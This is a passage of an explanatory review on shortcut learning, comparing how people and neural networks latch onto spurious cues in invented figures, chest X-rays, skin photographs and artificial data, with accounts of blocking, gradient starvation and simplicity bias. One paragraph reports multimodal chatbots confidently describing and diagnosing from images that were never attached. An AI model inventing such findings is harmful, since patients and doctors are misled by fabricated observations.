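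These limits also don't stop people from relying on a spurious cue that is easy to use. The bushfire experts relied on whether a fire was a back burn, which takes no effort to notice or remember.

None of the participants was an expert in these figures, and experts can learn cues that novices miss, as the neonatal nurses did. A few hundred brief looks at coloured bars cannot show what someone would notice after years of looking at them, especially if a colleague pointed out the signs in case after case.

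### Rules and resemblance

A learner can use a spurious cue without preferring it. In what psychologists call exemplar-based generalisation, the learner judges each new case by its overall resemblance to stored examples, so every property of those examples counts, including irrelevant ones. Rule-based generalisation uses only as many properties as it needs to separate the categories.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) introduces a way to distinguish a preference for a cue from a reliance on resemblance. In its illustration, green shapes are called "dax" and purple ones "fep". Each learner sees one of three sets of examples and then names a green circle.

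| Training set | Examples of "dax" | Examples of "fep" | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Depends on the preferred cue | Depends on the preferred cue |
| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | Dax | Either |

*What a learner should call a green circle. In the last row, the exemplar-based learner is assumed to have no preference for colour or shape.*

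In the cue-conflict set, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows which cue the learner prefers. In the partial-exposure set, feps come in both shapes, so a rule-based learner can infer that shape doesn't matter. For an exemplar-based learner, resemblance supports both names, because the green circle matches the dax in colour and one of the feps in shape. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure reliance on resemblance by how much accuracy falls from the zero-shot set to the partial-exposure set.

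The researchers applied this to film reviews. They trained a small network to classify reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant cue because it is about equally common in both kinds. They selected the training reviews to match the three sets, then tested the network on the combination of word and opinion missing from its training. In the cue-conflict condition its accuracy was only 19.7%, so it relied much more on the word than on the opinion. When no training review contained "film", accuracy was 84%. When the word appeared in some reviews of one kind only, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

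Extra examples did similar harm on photographs of celebrities. A network learned to tell men from women and then had to classify blond men, whom it had not seen in training. It scored 75.1% when the training set had no blond women and 60.2% when they were included. The rule that worked without the blond women also worked for them, but including them associated blond hair with the label "woman".

Blond hair also became correlated with being a woman in that training set, so the network might just have been responding to the correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that other training sets with an equally strong correlation caused little or no fall in accuracy. Those sets, however, included some examples of the combination the researchers tested, which would help almost any learner. The comparison shows that the strength of a correlation does not by itself determine what a network will do,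 but it doesn't establish that resemblance was the cause.

The study tested no people. It cites earlier psychology research to claim that people typically follow the rule in the partial-exposure condition, though it acknowledges that people generalise both from rules and from exemplars. The contrast between exemplar-based networks and rule-following people is therefore less certain than the results with invented figures, where people and networks both did the task.

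### Newer networks

The networks in these comparisons were mostly older designs. Most current language models are transformers, which can learn by adjusting their weights in training or from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

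Small transformers trained on artificial data relied entirely on the rule when they had learned the examples in training. When the same kind of examples came in the prompt, they relied entirely on resemblance to the examples. A language model with 70 billion weights relied partly on the rule even with examples in the prompt, while one with a billion relied almost entirely on resemblance. A network's reliance on resemblance therefore depends on its size, what it learned from, and whether the examples are in its training data or its prompt.

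Vision-language models often lean towards shape, as people do. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by giving them a few examples, such as a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and asking about a yellow cube. The models generally went by shape, and in the naming tasks they did so more with photographs than with written descriptions. In the descriptions, they leaned towards whichever property came first, so putting the colour first made them less likely to go by shape. A person reading the same description might also take the first word as a hint about what matters.

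*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models directly. Thirty people and five models saw an object with a made-up name beside an altered version of it, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Some objects were familiar and others were invented. Both people and models judged the shared name least acceptable when parts were removed or added or the shape was deformed, and much more acceptable when the texture or colour changed.

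But the models were far more permissive. Halfway along the scale of alterations, people's average ratings for objects with missing parts or deformed shapes had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. Shown pairs of completely different objects, one model still gave a 6 in 30% of cases. A model can therefore match people on which changes matter most and still differ widely from them on what counts as the same thing.

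All five models were small or older, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the newest ones may be stricter. Neither study gave the models a cue that predicted better than shape, so it is unclear whether they would keep using shape, as people did, or abandon it, as ResNet-50 did.

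## Do doctors and diagnostic networks fail on the same unfamiliar patients?

Doctors and neural networks judge the same X-rays and skin photographs, and both meet patients unlike those they learned from. Medicine therefore lets us compare experts with networks, which invented figures made of coloured bars do not, since nobody is an expert on them. The best-known X-ray studies tested only networks, but studies of skin disease have also tested doctors, so they allow a more direct comparison.

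### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used X-rays from a third source, a network of hospitals in Indiana, only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

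The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new patients there, 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. The one trained at the NIH scored 0.750 on patients there, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. The drops in Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random, nearly three-quarters of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861. In Indiana,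 where this cue was useless, the network scored 0.815.

Networks can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced it highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. These heatmaps came from the hospital-recognition network, although Bell and Wang describe the token as something the pneumonia network had learned to detect.

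The evidence that pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue comes from another experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
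| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on patients from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it did on patients in Indiana. This is the same pattern as in the worked example at the start, but in real patients.

A network used in only one hospital can still rely on spurious cues. One network told Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a diagnostic network could use the department as a cue. The researchers later found that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

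Zech and colleagues did not test doctors. A radiologist would be unlikely to diagnose pneumonia from a metal token. But doctors also learn how common a disease is where they work, and one who moved to a hospital with less pneumonia might overdiagnose it for a while, although the doctor, unlike the network, would know about the move.

### COVID-19 and the edges of the image

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of patients with the disease from one source and patients without it from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a network of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Its 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and its negative ones came from the NIH. The network lost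 half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

They then edited images to find the cues. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient about a millionfold. Moving the shoulders to the top of another negative image, where they tended to appear in the source of the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. Both increases were much larger than the changes usually produced by moving random patches of the same size, though each figure comes from a single example.

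The outside test in Spain revealed only part of the problem. Patients' positions differed in the same way there, so some of the accuracy that survived was also suspect. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of the disease.

### Newer imaging models

Those networks are now outdated, and some later systems generalize better. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies from 2022 to 2025, most of which found small drops in performance at outside hospitals. For example, the AUC of a commercial system for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

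A network that loses little accuracy on another hospital's records may still be using a shortcut, because a cue can be reliable in every hospital's records but fail when a patient needs a diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled as showing the condition also show a drain. A patient who has just reached the emergency department has no drain yet, so a network that relies on drains could miss the collapsed lung even if it did well on records from every hospital.

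Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older network that had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But the true gap is uncertain because the "no drain" labels for patients without a collapsed lung were unreliable. Three of the five images they inspected did contain a drain.

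Another test, described in *RoentMod* (2025), uses a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy person's X-ray. When the program added one disease, every diagnostic model tested also changed its predictions for all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the prediction for a hernia. Some diseases occur together, so such a change is not always a mistake. But a model that responds to any abnormality by predicting several diseases is not recognising each by its own signs.

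### Chatbots without the picture

Multimodal chatbots, which accept images as well as text, have another possible shortcut, which is to infer the answer from the question's text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one set and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the other.

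A written case history can legitimately point to a diagnosis, so the researchers also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. They then altered the answer options.

| GPT-5's accuracy | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

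*Guessing gives 20%.*

Without the image, GPT-5 scored nearly twice as well as random guessing, but this advantage disappeared when the wrong options came from unrelated questions, so it had evidently been using the original options to help find the answer. With the image, it scored higher when the wrong options came from unrelated questions, so it was using the picture as well.

Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign that models had memorised links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the new images and repeated its old answers would have scored below 20%, so GPT-5 must often have changed its answer to fit the new image. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

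An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, mostly because it refused to answer. Refusing is the better response when a patient's photograph fails to upload. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that when newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were asked about images that were never attached, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When medical images were missing, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, more often than it reported normal findings.

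Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any images. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat the leading chatbots, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, the model had trained on thousands of the benchmark's questions, and its skill would be useless for a patient who arrived with only an X-ray. A network can therefore outscore doctors on a medical test by using cues unrelated to the patient.

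Chatbots have done much worse on hard cases that depend on the image. GPT-5 got 30% of the 50 cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) right, well below radiologists. Newer models still have trouble with images. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases and reports that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. They can stop too early in this way even when the first finding is a good cue.

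### Rulers and pen marks

Photographs of skin also contain cues like the metal token. A doctor who is worried about a mole may lay a ruler beside it or circle it in ink before taking the picture. Networks trained on such pictures have learned to treat rulers and ink as signs of cancer. These marks are informative because they reflect a doctor's suspicion, but they don't help someone photographing a mole at home.

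*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best program's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on more varied images. Shortcuts cannot explain the whole drop, because performance was affected by diseases absent from the training data as well as by marks and other artefacts.

### Doctors and darker skin

Dermatologists commonly classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Types V and VI make up only 5.8% of the more than 1.1 million public images collected in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026). Both types are also scarce in textbooks and in doctors' training (Groh, Badri and colleagues, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 2024).

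Groh and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. The doctors looked at single photographs, mostly of inflammatory diseases, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Dermatologists included the correct diagnosis 38% of the time, and primary-care physicians 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin.

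The gap was larger than average for some diseases. Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right less often on dark skin by 20 percentage points for Lyme disease, 19 for the rash pityriasis rosea, and 18 for eczema. The textbook sign of Lyme disease is a red or pink bull's-eye rash, but on darker skin it may look brown, black or purple. Eczema tends to be red on light skin and purple on dark skin.

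Redness may therefore be a spurious cue of the locally valid kind, like the neonatal nurses' signs of infection. Lichen planus was the only main disease that dermatologists diagnosed better on dark skin, although the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the account, because its classic sign is a violet colour that is more common on dark skin. But the researchers did not test which cues the doctors used, and a doctor who knows that redness is unreliable on dark skin may still not know what to look for instead.

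There is some evidence that lack of practice contributes to doctors' errors on dark skin. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Years of experience made no significant difference, so the kind of patients they had treated may have mattered more than how long they had practiced. But among dermatologists, the mix of patients made no significant difference.

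The dermatologists recommended fewer biopsies on dark skin than on light skin for a potentially fatal lymphoma, but more for eczema and pityriasis rosea, which are common and not life-threatening.

### Networks and dermatologists on the same lesions

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tested networks and dermatologists on the same 656 photographs. The task was to tell cancers from harmless lesions, and a biopsy had confirmed each diagnosis. The researchers matched patients with light skin (types I and II) as closely as they could to patients with dark skin (types V and VI) by diagnosis, age and sex.

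| Network | AUC in its original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after further training | Dark skin, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Not done | Not done |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm did no better than guessing. But most of each network's drop in performance appeared even on light skin, so skin colour can't be the main reason for it. The collection included rare diseases, and its harmless lesions had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy. It also consisted of ordinary clinic photographs, while HAM 10000 had been trained only on close-ups taken through a special magnifier.

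Photo quality did not differ significantly between the light-skin and dark-skin groups. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) notes that some of DeepDerm's training images came from the same sites, which makes hospital cues a less likely explanation for its performance gap between the groups. Training methods meant to protect the worst-performing group did not narrow DeepDerm's gap. Further training on the new, more diverse images closed the gap for both networks that the researchers could retrain.

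This suggests that the photographs of dark skin contained enough information and that the networks had lacked suitable examples. However, the further training and the test used the same collection, so the improvement might be smaller at another clinic. No one identified which cues had failed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports an average AUC difference of 0.07 between darker and lighter skin across other studies.

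Three dermatologists who also judged the photographs recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. With rare diseases excluded, the figures were 93% and 62%, so rare diseases do not explain the gap. The retrained networks did better than the dermatologists on dark skin, which again suggests that the photographs contained usable signs, though the dermatologists had no chance to practise on the collection. The samples were small, with 49 cancers on light skin and 48 on dark.

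### Did advice from a network help?

Groh and colleagues also showed the doctors a network's suggested diagnosis and let them revise their answers. The network was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, its advice raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians.

The network's suggestions also widened primary-care physicians' gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points, but did not significantly change the dermatologists' gap. Groh and colleagues suggest that the generalists knew too little about disease on dark skin to tell which suggestions they could rule out. If so, a network that treats both groups of patients equally can still help one group more, because the doctor has to judge its suggestions.

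### How far do the failures overlap?

Doctors and networks can both do worse on unfamiliar patients without misdiagnosing the same people. On dark skin, the dermatologists in Daneshjou and colleagues' test missed 41% of the cancers and DeepDerm missed 77%. At least 18% of the cancers must therefore have been missed by both, but DeepDerm must also have missed at least 36% that the dermatologists caught.

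Networks may have learned some of the shared errors from doctors. Dermatologists labeled many skin-image collections from photographs alone, so a network can learn a doctor's mistake as the right answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the HAM 10000 network also did worse on dark skin, even though biopsies had confirmed every cancer in its training data.

Doctors probably do worse on dark skin because they rely on redness and have too little practice with the signs that replace it. There is good evidence that a shortage of examples contributes to the networks' errors, but the cues they relied on remain unknown. Textbooks and image collections both contain few patients with dark skin, and that shortage can make doctors and networks less accurate on the same patients even if they use different cues.

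## Why does a learner settle on one cue and neglect the others?

In most of the cases so far, the learner had more than one cue to choose from. The waterbird photographs showed both a bird and a background, and the invented figures had both a shape and a coloured patch. Psychologists used animal experiments to work out how one cue can crowd out another. Engineers had been using the rule they arrived at in 1972 to train networks since 1960.

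### Learning from surprise

In an experiment published in 1969, Leon Kamin taught animals that a light predicted an electric shock. He then played a tone along with the light before each shock. These animals learned almost nothing about the tone, whereas animals without the earlier training on the light did learn about it. Psychologists call this effect blocking. The tone predicted the shock equally well for both groups, so pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough for an animal to learn the connection.

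Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only as much as an outcome surprises them. In their rule, as Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, present it, the strength V of each cue present on a trial changes by

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

Here α is the cue's salience, how noticeable it is, and β is a learning rate. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, or zero if the outcome does not occur. ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, which is the animal's expectation. The bracketed term is therefore the error, the part of the outcome the animal did not expect.

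All the cues present share this error. Once the light fully predicts the shock, the error is close to zero, and the tone gains nothing no matter how often it accompanies the light. The rule also explains overshadowing, in which two new cues appear together from the start and the more salient one gains most of the strength. The less salient cue might have reached full strength if it had appeared alone.

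Even the cage can act as a competing cue. Rescorla found in 1968 that animals learned less about a tone if they also received shocks without it. Under the rule, those extra shocks strengthen the link between the cage and the shock, and the cage then partly blocks the tone.

People show blocking in tasks such as diagnosing a food allergy. In a design described in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, participants first learn that apples cause an allergic reaction, and then that apples eaten with a second food do too. The rule predicts that they will suspect the second food less than two control foods that appeared only together, although all three preceded the reaction equally often.

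### The same rule in a network

The simplest kind of network makes a prediction by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960, changes each weight by a learning rate times the prediction error times the input. Gluck and Bower show that the delta rule becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule if we read weights as associative strengths and code each cue as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with many layers, generalises the delta rule by passing the error back from the output to the earlier layers.

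A small example shows how cues compete in such a network. Suppose the right answer is either +1 or −1, and two cues always have the same value as the answer. The first cue has a salience of 0.4 and the second 0.1. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 1.

| Trial | Error before learning | Weight of first cue | Weight of second cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
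| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

*Errors are for a case where the answer is +1. When it is −1, the signs of the error and the cues reverse, and the weights change in the same way.*

The first cue gains four times as much as the second on every trial, until no error remains. The network then stops learning, even though it could have relied on either cue alone.

If the first cue reverses, it is −1 when the answer is +1, while the second cue is still +1. The prediction is then −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the network gives the wrong answer every time. If the first cue disappeared instead, the prediction would be 0.2, which still has the right sign. In the terms used for texture and shape, the network prefers the first cue but doesn't depend on it. If the network had learned the first cue alone before the second was introduced, blocking would have kept the second weight at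 zero, and the prediction without the first cue would have been 0.

The example also suggests why networks rely on large areas of a picture. Suppose one cue fills four pixels and another fills one, and all the pixels are equally bright. Each pixel's weight grows by the same amount, so the four pixels together gain four times as much weight as the one. A background that covers most of a photograph can overshadow the bird in the same way.

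### When the cues are imperfect

Salience determines how the weight is split between the cues in this example only because the cues are redundant. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict the training cases perfectly, so the final weights depend on their starting values and how fast each one grows.

If each cue is sometimes wrong when the other is right, one pair of weights gives the smallest average squared error, and the delta rule moves towards it however salient each cue is. Gluck and Bower note that linear regression gives the same weights. In the first section's worked example, where the spurious cue is right 95% of the time, the core cue is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the best weights are 0.76 for the spurious cue and 0.22 for the core cue, even if the core cue is much more salient.

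Salience still affects the order of learning. If the core cue had a salience of 0.4 and the spurious cue 0.1, the core cue's weight would at first grow about three times as fast. If training stopped early enough, the network would rely on the core cue, but with further training it would switch to the spurious one.

### A test on student diagnosticians

Gluck and Bower tested whether people learn by the same rule. Nineteen students read the charts of 250 invented patients, who each had at least one of four symptoms, such as puffy eyes or stomach cramps. The students diagnosed each patient with one of two made-up diseases and then learned the right answer. One disease was three times as common as the other.

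The symptom most typical of the rare disease appeared in 69% of patients with that disease and 23% of patients with the common one. Because the common disease had three times as many patients, those with the symptom were evenly split between the two diseases. A student who kept an accurate count would say that a patient with the symptom had a 50% chance of having the rare disease.

The delta rule gives a different answer. When this symptom occurred with the common disease, other symptoms usually accompanied it and shared the credit for predicting that disease. With the rare disease, it more often occurred alone. Its weight should therefore settle at 0.43, where positive weights favour the rare disease. When asked what share of all patients with the symptom had the rare disease, the students said 67% on average.

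The result fits the delta rule, but it also fits other explanations. A student who ignored how common the diseases were would have said 75%, which is close to the result. Of the patients who had only this symptom, 67% had the rare disease, so students who pictured such a patient would have given the right answer to a different question. When students diagnosed patients from their full set of symptoms, their answers differed by an average of 0.03 from the true proportions for each combination of symptoms and 0.07 from the delta rule's predictions. Memory for whole combinations could therefore explain these diagnoses slightly better than the rule does.

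Gluck and Bower report two further experiments that support the rule. But Melz, Cheng and colleagues calculated the weights that the rule eventually reaches in a categorisation task studied by David Shanks, and found that they differed systematically from people's judgments. It seems safe to say that people judge a cue partly by the other cues that appear with it, which is the central idea of cue competition, but the evidence for the exact equation is weaker.

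### Why deeper networks favour available cues

Modern networks are nonlinear, and they can favour an easy cue even when the training cases contain enough information to prefer another. Hermann and colleagues studied this using artificial examples in which they could set each cue's predictivity and availability separately.

Each example contained two hidden numbers, one for the core cue and one for the shortcut cue. A cue's predictivity was the probability that the sign of its number matched the right answer. The researchers mixed the two numbers into a list of 100 inputs. They made a cue more available by amplifying it, for example by repeating it or increasing its range. They made a cue less available by passing it through extra layers of random nonlinear transformations, which a network would have to undo to recover the cue.

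One measure, shortcut bias, is a network's reliance on the shortcut cue minus that of the best possible classifier for the same data. A network that uses a good shortcut exactly as much as the statistics justify therefore has a bias of zero, and the highest possible bias is 1.

When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they also preferred a less predictive cue to a core cue that was 90% predictive. One network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue, deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, as expected from regression on cues that are wrong on different examples, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias.

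The paper also mathematically analyses very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network does not tend to favour amplified cues. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplification and μ, where μ is a number that rises with predictivity. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to a cue with 85% predictivity than to one with 90% once the first cue's amplification is about 1.24 times as great.

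That threshold is only rough. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth-order term of the calculation, so the proof shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The evidence for a large bias comes from the experiments.

The same thing happens with pictures. When a circle and a square each indicated the answer by their colour, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied more on the larger object even when its colour was less reliable. Hermann and colleagues also retrained the network on Waterbirds while varying how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in unusual places fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would have. Making the bird bigger, covering patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised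 accuracy on those birds.

### Gradient starvation

The gradient is the calculation that determines how much each weight should change. In 2021, Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues used the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a network reduces its error with some of the useful cues and never learns the rest. Suppose a network initially gives the right answer a probability of 50%. The usual training signal is proportional to the gap between that probability and 100%. If an easy cue soon raises the probability to 99%, the signal from that example falls from 0.5 to 0.01, leaving little signal for learning the other cues.

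This is much the same process as blocking and overshadowing, but we still need to explain why one cue gets ahead of the others. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, studied this with pictures of simple objects. In one set, horizontal rectangles were red or blue and vertical ones were green or magenta, so networks could learn the task from either orientation or colour.

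Four widely used networks learned colour or texture and ignored shape. They were right about half the time when only shape was available and almost always wrong when the cues conflicted. Several smaller networks behaved similarly. But small convolutional networks trained on grey objects, where only shape was informative, reached nearly 100% accuracy. These networks could learn shape but did not when an easier cue was present. Some other designs could not learn shape even from the grey objects, so the presence of an easier cue does not explain every failure.

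Jarvers and Neumann then examined how learning from one picture changed a network's response to others. In networks that relied on colour, pictures that affected one another tended to belong to the same category, so the weight changes reinforced each other. This was not the case in networks that relied on shape. When the researchers made the weight changes that favoured colour or texture less aligned, networks learned shape. Because the researchers changed the alignment directly, this is stronger evidence about the cause than a record of which cue networks learned first.

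### Simplicity bias

Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to end up with simple solutions when many different settings of their weights would fit the training examples. This may be because far more settings produce simple solutions than complex ones. The bias generally helps networks handle new cases, since a simple rule is less likely to have fitted accidents in the data, but it does harm when the simple rule uses a spurious cue.

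Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network, ten times each, on pictures of shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the category perfectly. They then tested the networks on combinations in which the cues disagreed. All three kinds relied most on colour, and two of them used almost nothing else. ResNet20, a small convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not available as a cue, size took its place.

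The researchers estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label the training pictures by that cue with less than 1% error.

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The order exactly matches which cues the networks relied on most. Solutions based on colour were also more stable. When the researchers disturbed the weights of a network that used colour and retrained it, it went back to using colour. Networks that used other cues tended to switch to colour after a large enough disturbance.

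Four cues are a small sample, and the measure of complexity depends on the network. Orientation might be quite simple for a program written to compare angles. The result is that networks are biased toward cues that are simple for networks of that kind, so simplicity is one form of availability.

Simplicity and gradient starvation are compatible explanations. Simplicity can determine which cue a network learns first, and the drop in error from learning that cue can then prevent the network from learning the others.

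### Changing what the network has to learn

If starvation causes shortcuts, a training method that leaves the network with error to reduce after it has learned one cue should make them less common. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested such a method. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture, whereas a generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like, well enough to produce them. To classify a new picture, it picks the label that makes that picture most likely. A network that has learned that waterbirds usually appear near water still has error to reduce, because it must also account for the bird.

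| Data | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, generative | Accuracy on hard cases, ordinary | Accuracy on hard cases, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

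*Averages are for in-distribution tests. The hard cases are slides from a new hospital, the worst region in later satellite images, and the worst group in the other three rows.*

The image results do not isolate the cause, because the two kinds of classifier had different designs and sizes. The comparison on online comments isolates it better, because the researchers trained the same network design in three ways to recognise toxic comments. Ordinary training gave 35.7% accuracy in the worst group. Training the network to predict the text as well, without using the label, gave 35.4%, and generative training gave 61.4%. Learning more about the text did not help unless the network learned how the text depended on the label.

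Li and colleagues also measured the training signal on the comments. In the ordinary classifier, the signal from typical examples quickly vanished, as the starvation account predicts, while in the generative classifier it grew slightly. The improvement came with a drop in average accuracy, from 91.4% to 79.8% in the matched comparison.

Their artificial data also limit the claim that linear learners reach the best weights. Each example had 1,026 inputs, made up of a core cue that could classify every case by itself, a spurious cue that was right 90% of the time, and noise. An ordinary linear classifier gave the spurious cue considerable weight until it had seen thousands of examples, whereas a linear generative classifier gave it almost none after 16. But with a noisier core cue, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Generative training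 favours consistent cues, so it avoids a spurious cue only if the core cue is more consistent.

### When a more common shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found cases where a network learned more of the true rule when a shortcut worked more often, which is the opposite of what starvation would seem to imply. They gave small transformers lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and asked whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to say whether the largest number was odd or even. They tested the transformers only on lists where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

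| How often the shortcut was right in training | Smaller model learned the true rule | Larger model learned the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

*The smaller model had one layer and the larger had two, with twice as many attention heads, the parts that combine information from different places in the list. There were 30 runs per cell.*

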